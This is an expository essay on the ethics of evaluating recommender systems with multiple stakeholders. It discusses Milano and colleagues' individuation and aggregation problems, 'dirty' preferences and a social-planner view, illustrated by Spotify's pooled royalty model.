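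One difficulty is identifying whose preferences to satisfy. A recommender has a record for each account, but a family may share an account, and one person may have several. If a father watches war films and his daughter watches cartoons, the system may infer a taste for animated war films that neither has, and satisfying it would benefit no one. Evaluators also have to decide whether to look at individuals or at groups. Shoppers may each prefer the cheapest product but, as a community, prefer less packaging and transport.

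Deciding where the list of stakeholders should end is also hard. Recommending a song can affect the popularity of its genre and eventually a country's musical culture. In the talk *Evaluating recommender systems*, Milano uses the term "individuation problem" for the mismatch between real stakeholders and those the system represents.

She calls the difficulty of comparing different groups' interests the "aggregation problem". A service may measure listeners' benefit in ratings and artists' benefit in royalties, but an evaluator can't work out from the data how much weight to give each. Groups also overlap. On a dating site, the same people are both users and items, and almost everyone is also a member of society, so an evaluator who adds up the groups' benefits may count some people twice.

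Economists can avoid comparing people's welfare by approving only changes that benefit someone and harm nobody. This idea underlies the Pareto frontier, which an operator can use to rule out wasteful systems. But it doesn't help the operator choose when listeners prefer system A and artists prefer system B, which is when the operator most needs guidance.

Milano and colleagues reply that most of these problems also affect recommenders that consider only users. Shared accounts spoil those systems' data too, and a shop that claims to serve only its customers may still push less popular products to clear its catalogue, balancing its own interests against theirs without telling them. Including other stakeholders explicitly makes such trade-offs visible. They think there is unlikely to be a general solution for where to draw the line, because nobody can foresee every consequence of a recommendation.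 Evaluators should state and justify their boundaries and leave them open to criticism.

These are good reasons to prefer an open list of stakeholders to a hidden one, but they do not show how to compare a listener's enjoyment with an artist's income. An operator could publish its weights and still have no good argument for them.

Some preferences are what economists call "dirty", meaning they rest on mistakes or conflict with the person's other aims, as when someone who cares about her health keeps choosing sugary snacks. The usual remedy is to work out the "laundered" preferences she would have without the mistakes. Milano and colleagues doubt that recommenders can often do this, because they offer so many options and have so little information about what a person understands. Recommendations also change what people want. If a service gives someone a taste for conspiracy videos and then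 satisfies it, an evaluator who equates welfare with satisfied preferences has to count that as a success.

They reply that people need some way to filter so many options, and that any way of presenting options influences choices. They therefore recommend regular audits and clearer explanations, so that people can use recommenders for their own purposes. These measures may reduce the harm, but an auditor would need some standard besides satisfied preferences to explain what was wrong with the conspiracy videos.

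Milano concludes in her talk that evaluators should take the perspective of a social planner, which in economics is an imagined decision-maker who considers everyone's interests and chooses the best overall outcome. In their paper, Milano and colleagues observe that recommenders already act somewhat like planners because they influence who gains from a platform. Their main example is Spotify's royalty system, which pools subscriptions and divides the money by each artist's share of all streams. Suppose Spotify has only two subscribers, who each pay €10, and keeps nothing for itself. One subscriber plays only a pop star, 90 times, and the other plays only a folk singer, 10 times. The star gets €18 and the singer gets €2. If each subscriber's money went to the artists they played, both artists would get €10.

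Under the pooled system, a recommender that gets the pop fan to listen for longer moves money away from the folk singer, even if the folk fan's listening doesn't change. A metric of listeners' satisfaction alone would not capture this, but a social planner would take it into account. Unlike the imaginary planner, a streaming company has interests of its own. Spotify says on its help pages, which Burke and colleagues quote, that it prioritises listener satisfaction but that commercial considerations, such as the cost of content, may influence recommendations. Such a company can use the planner's perspective to examine its effects on everyone, but it has a conflict of interest when it decides how much weight to give its own revenue.
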